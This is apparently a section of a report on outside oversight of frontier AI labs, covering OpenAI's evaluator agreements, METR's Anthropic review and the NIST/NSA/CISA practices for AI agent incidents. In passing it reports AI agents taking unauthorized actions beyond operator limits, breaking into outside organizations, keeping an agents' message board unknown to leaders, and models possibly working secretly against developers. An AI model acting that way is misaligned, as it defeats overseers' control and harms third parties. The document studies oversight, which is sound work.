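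OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. The table summarizes their tasks as ITPro describes them.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
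| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after training |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but thinks the terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

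Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Chat access matters a great deal for detecting drift, because an evaluator who sees only approved documents and people is likely to miss the same things as the company's leaders. Before the Hugging Face attack, one team had seen the agents' message board, but the leaders did not know about it.

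Employees also have to feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

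Even a well-informed evaluator may be unable to show the public much. METR spent 11 weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic, under an arrangement separate from the new one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others go faster. His reason is plausible, and METR's report still reached an uncomfortable conclusion about Anthropic. But readers have to rely on METR's judgment because they can't see most of its best evidence.

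Reviewers are under less production pressure when they have no launch date to meet. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies, including their most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals that do not depend on product launches. Repeated reviews also let evaluators compare a company with its own past. However, evaluators who return often enough may come to share the company's idea of what is normal.

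The US government has given developers a common vocabulary for incidents. On October 16, 2026, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definitions. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

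The second definition helps prevent drift because it does not depend on whether harm followed. OpenAI had given low severity ratings to several unwanted actions by its agents that happened to fail. Under the new definition, a developer could reasonably record such attempts as near misses. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also want developers to share near misses with the government, use outside auditors, and check that monitoring and shutdown controls work before restarting agents.

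The practices are weaker on who decides whether to start or resume a run. Under them, developers should do so only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. This makes clear who is responsible for the decision, but those people are also responsible for the schedule. The definitions also leave a gap by excluding actions that an attacker causes through prompt injection. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company objects that the practices are written for developers and offer little to the outside organizations that agents have broken into. He sells security services to such organizations, but about half of the incidents he counted did reach an outside party.

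### Why more rules may not be enough

Barkett and colleagues warn that new rules are "unlikely to be sufficient on their own", because normalization works through rule-following. The managers Vaughan studied had filled in the waivers and held the reviews. Every measure described here could fail in the same way. Staff could renew exceptions by copying last quarter's reasons, a premortem could produce the same five risks each time, and evaluators could stop asking for documents they expect the company to refuse.

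One proposal is to change the structure in which people apply the rules. That is better than adding another checklist, but structures consist of rules too, and a company can rewrite them, as NASA did with its technical authority. It matters more whether a rule still has an effect when everyone is busy and nobody is worried. An extra signature on a release form changes almost nothing then, because the person signing starts from the same precedent as everyone else. Rules that make exceptions lapse by default, or that keep a run paused until someone outside the project approves it, still have an effect.

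Such defaults last only as long as the company's leaders keep them, and leaders are under production pressure too. Barkett and colleagues therefore expect safeguards to hold up better if companies build them before competition peaks rather than in response to a failure. They do not test this, but NASA's reforms faded after Challenger, which is consistent with it. Most of the measures OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted from this list came after the incidents of July 2026.
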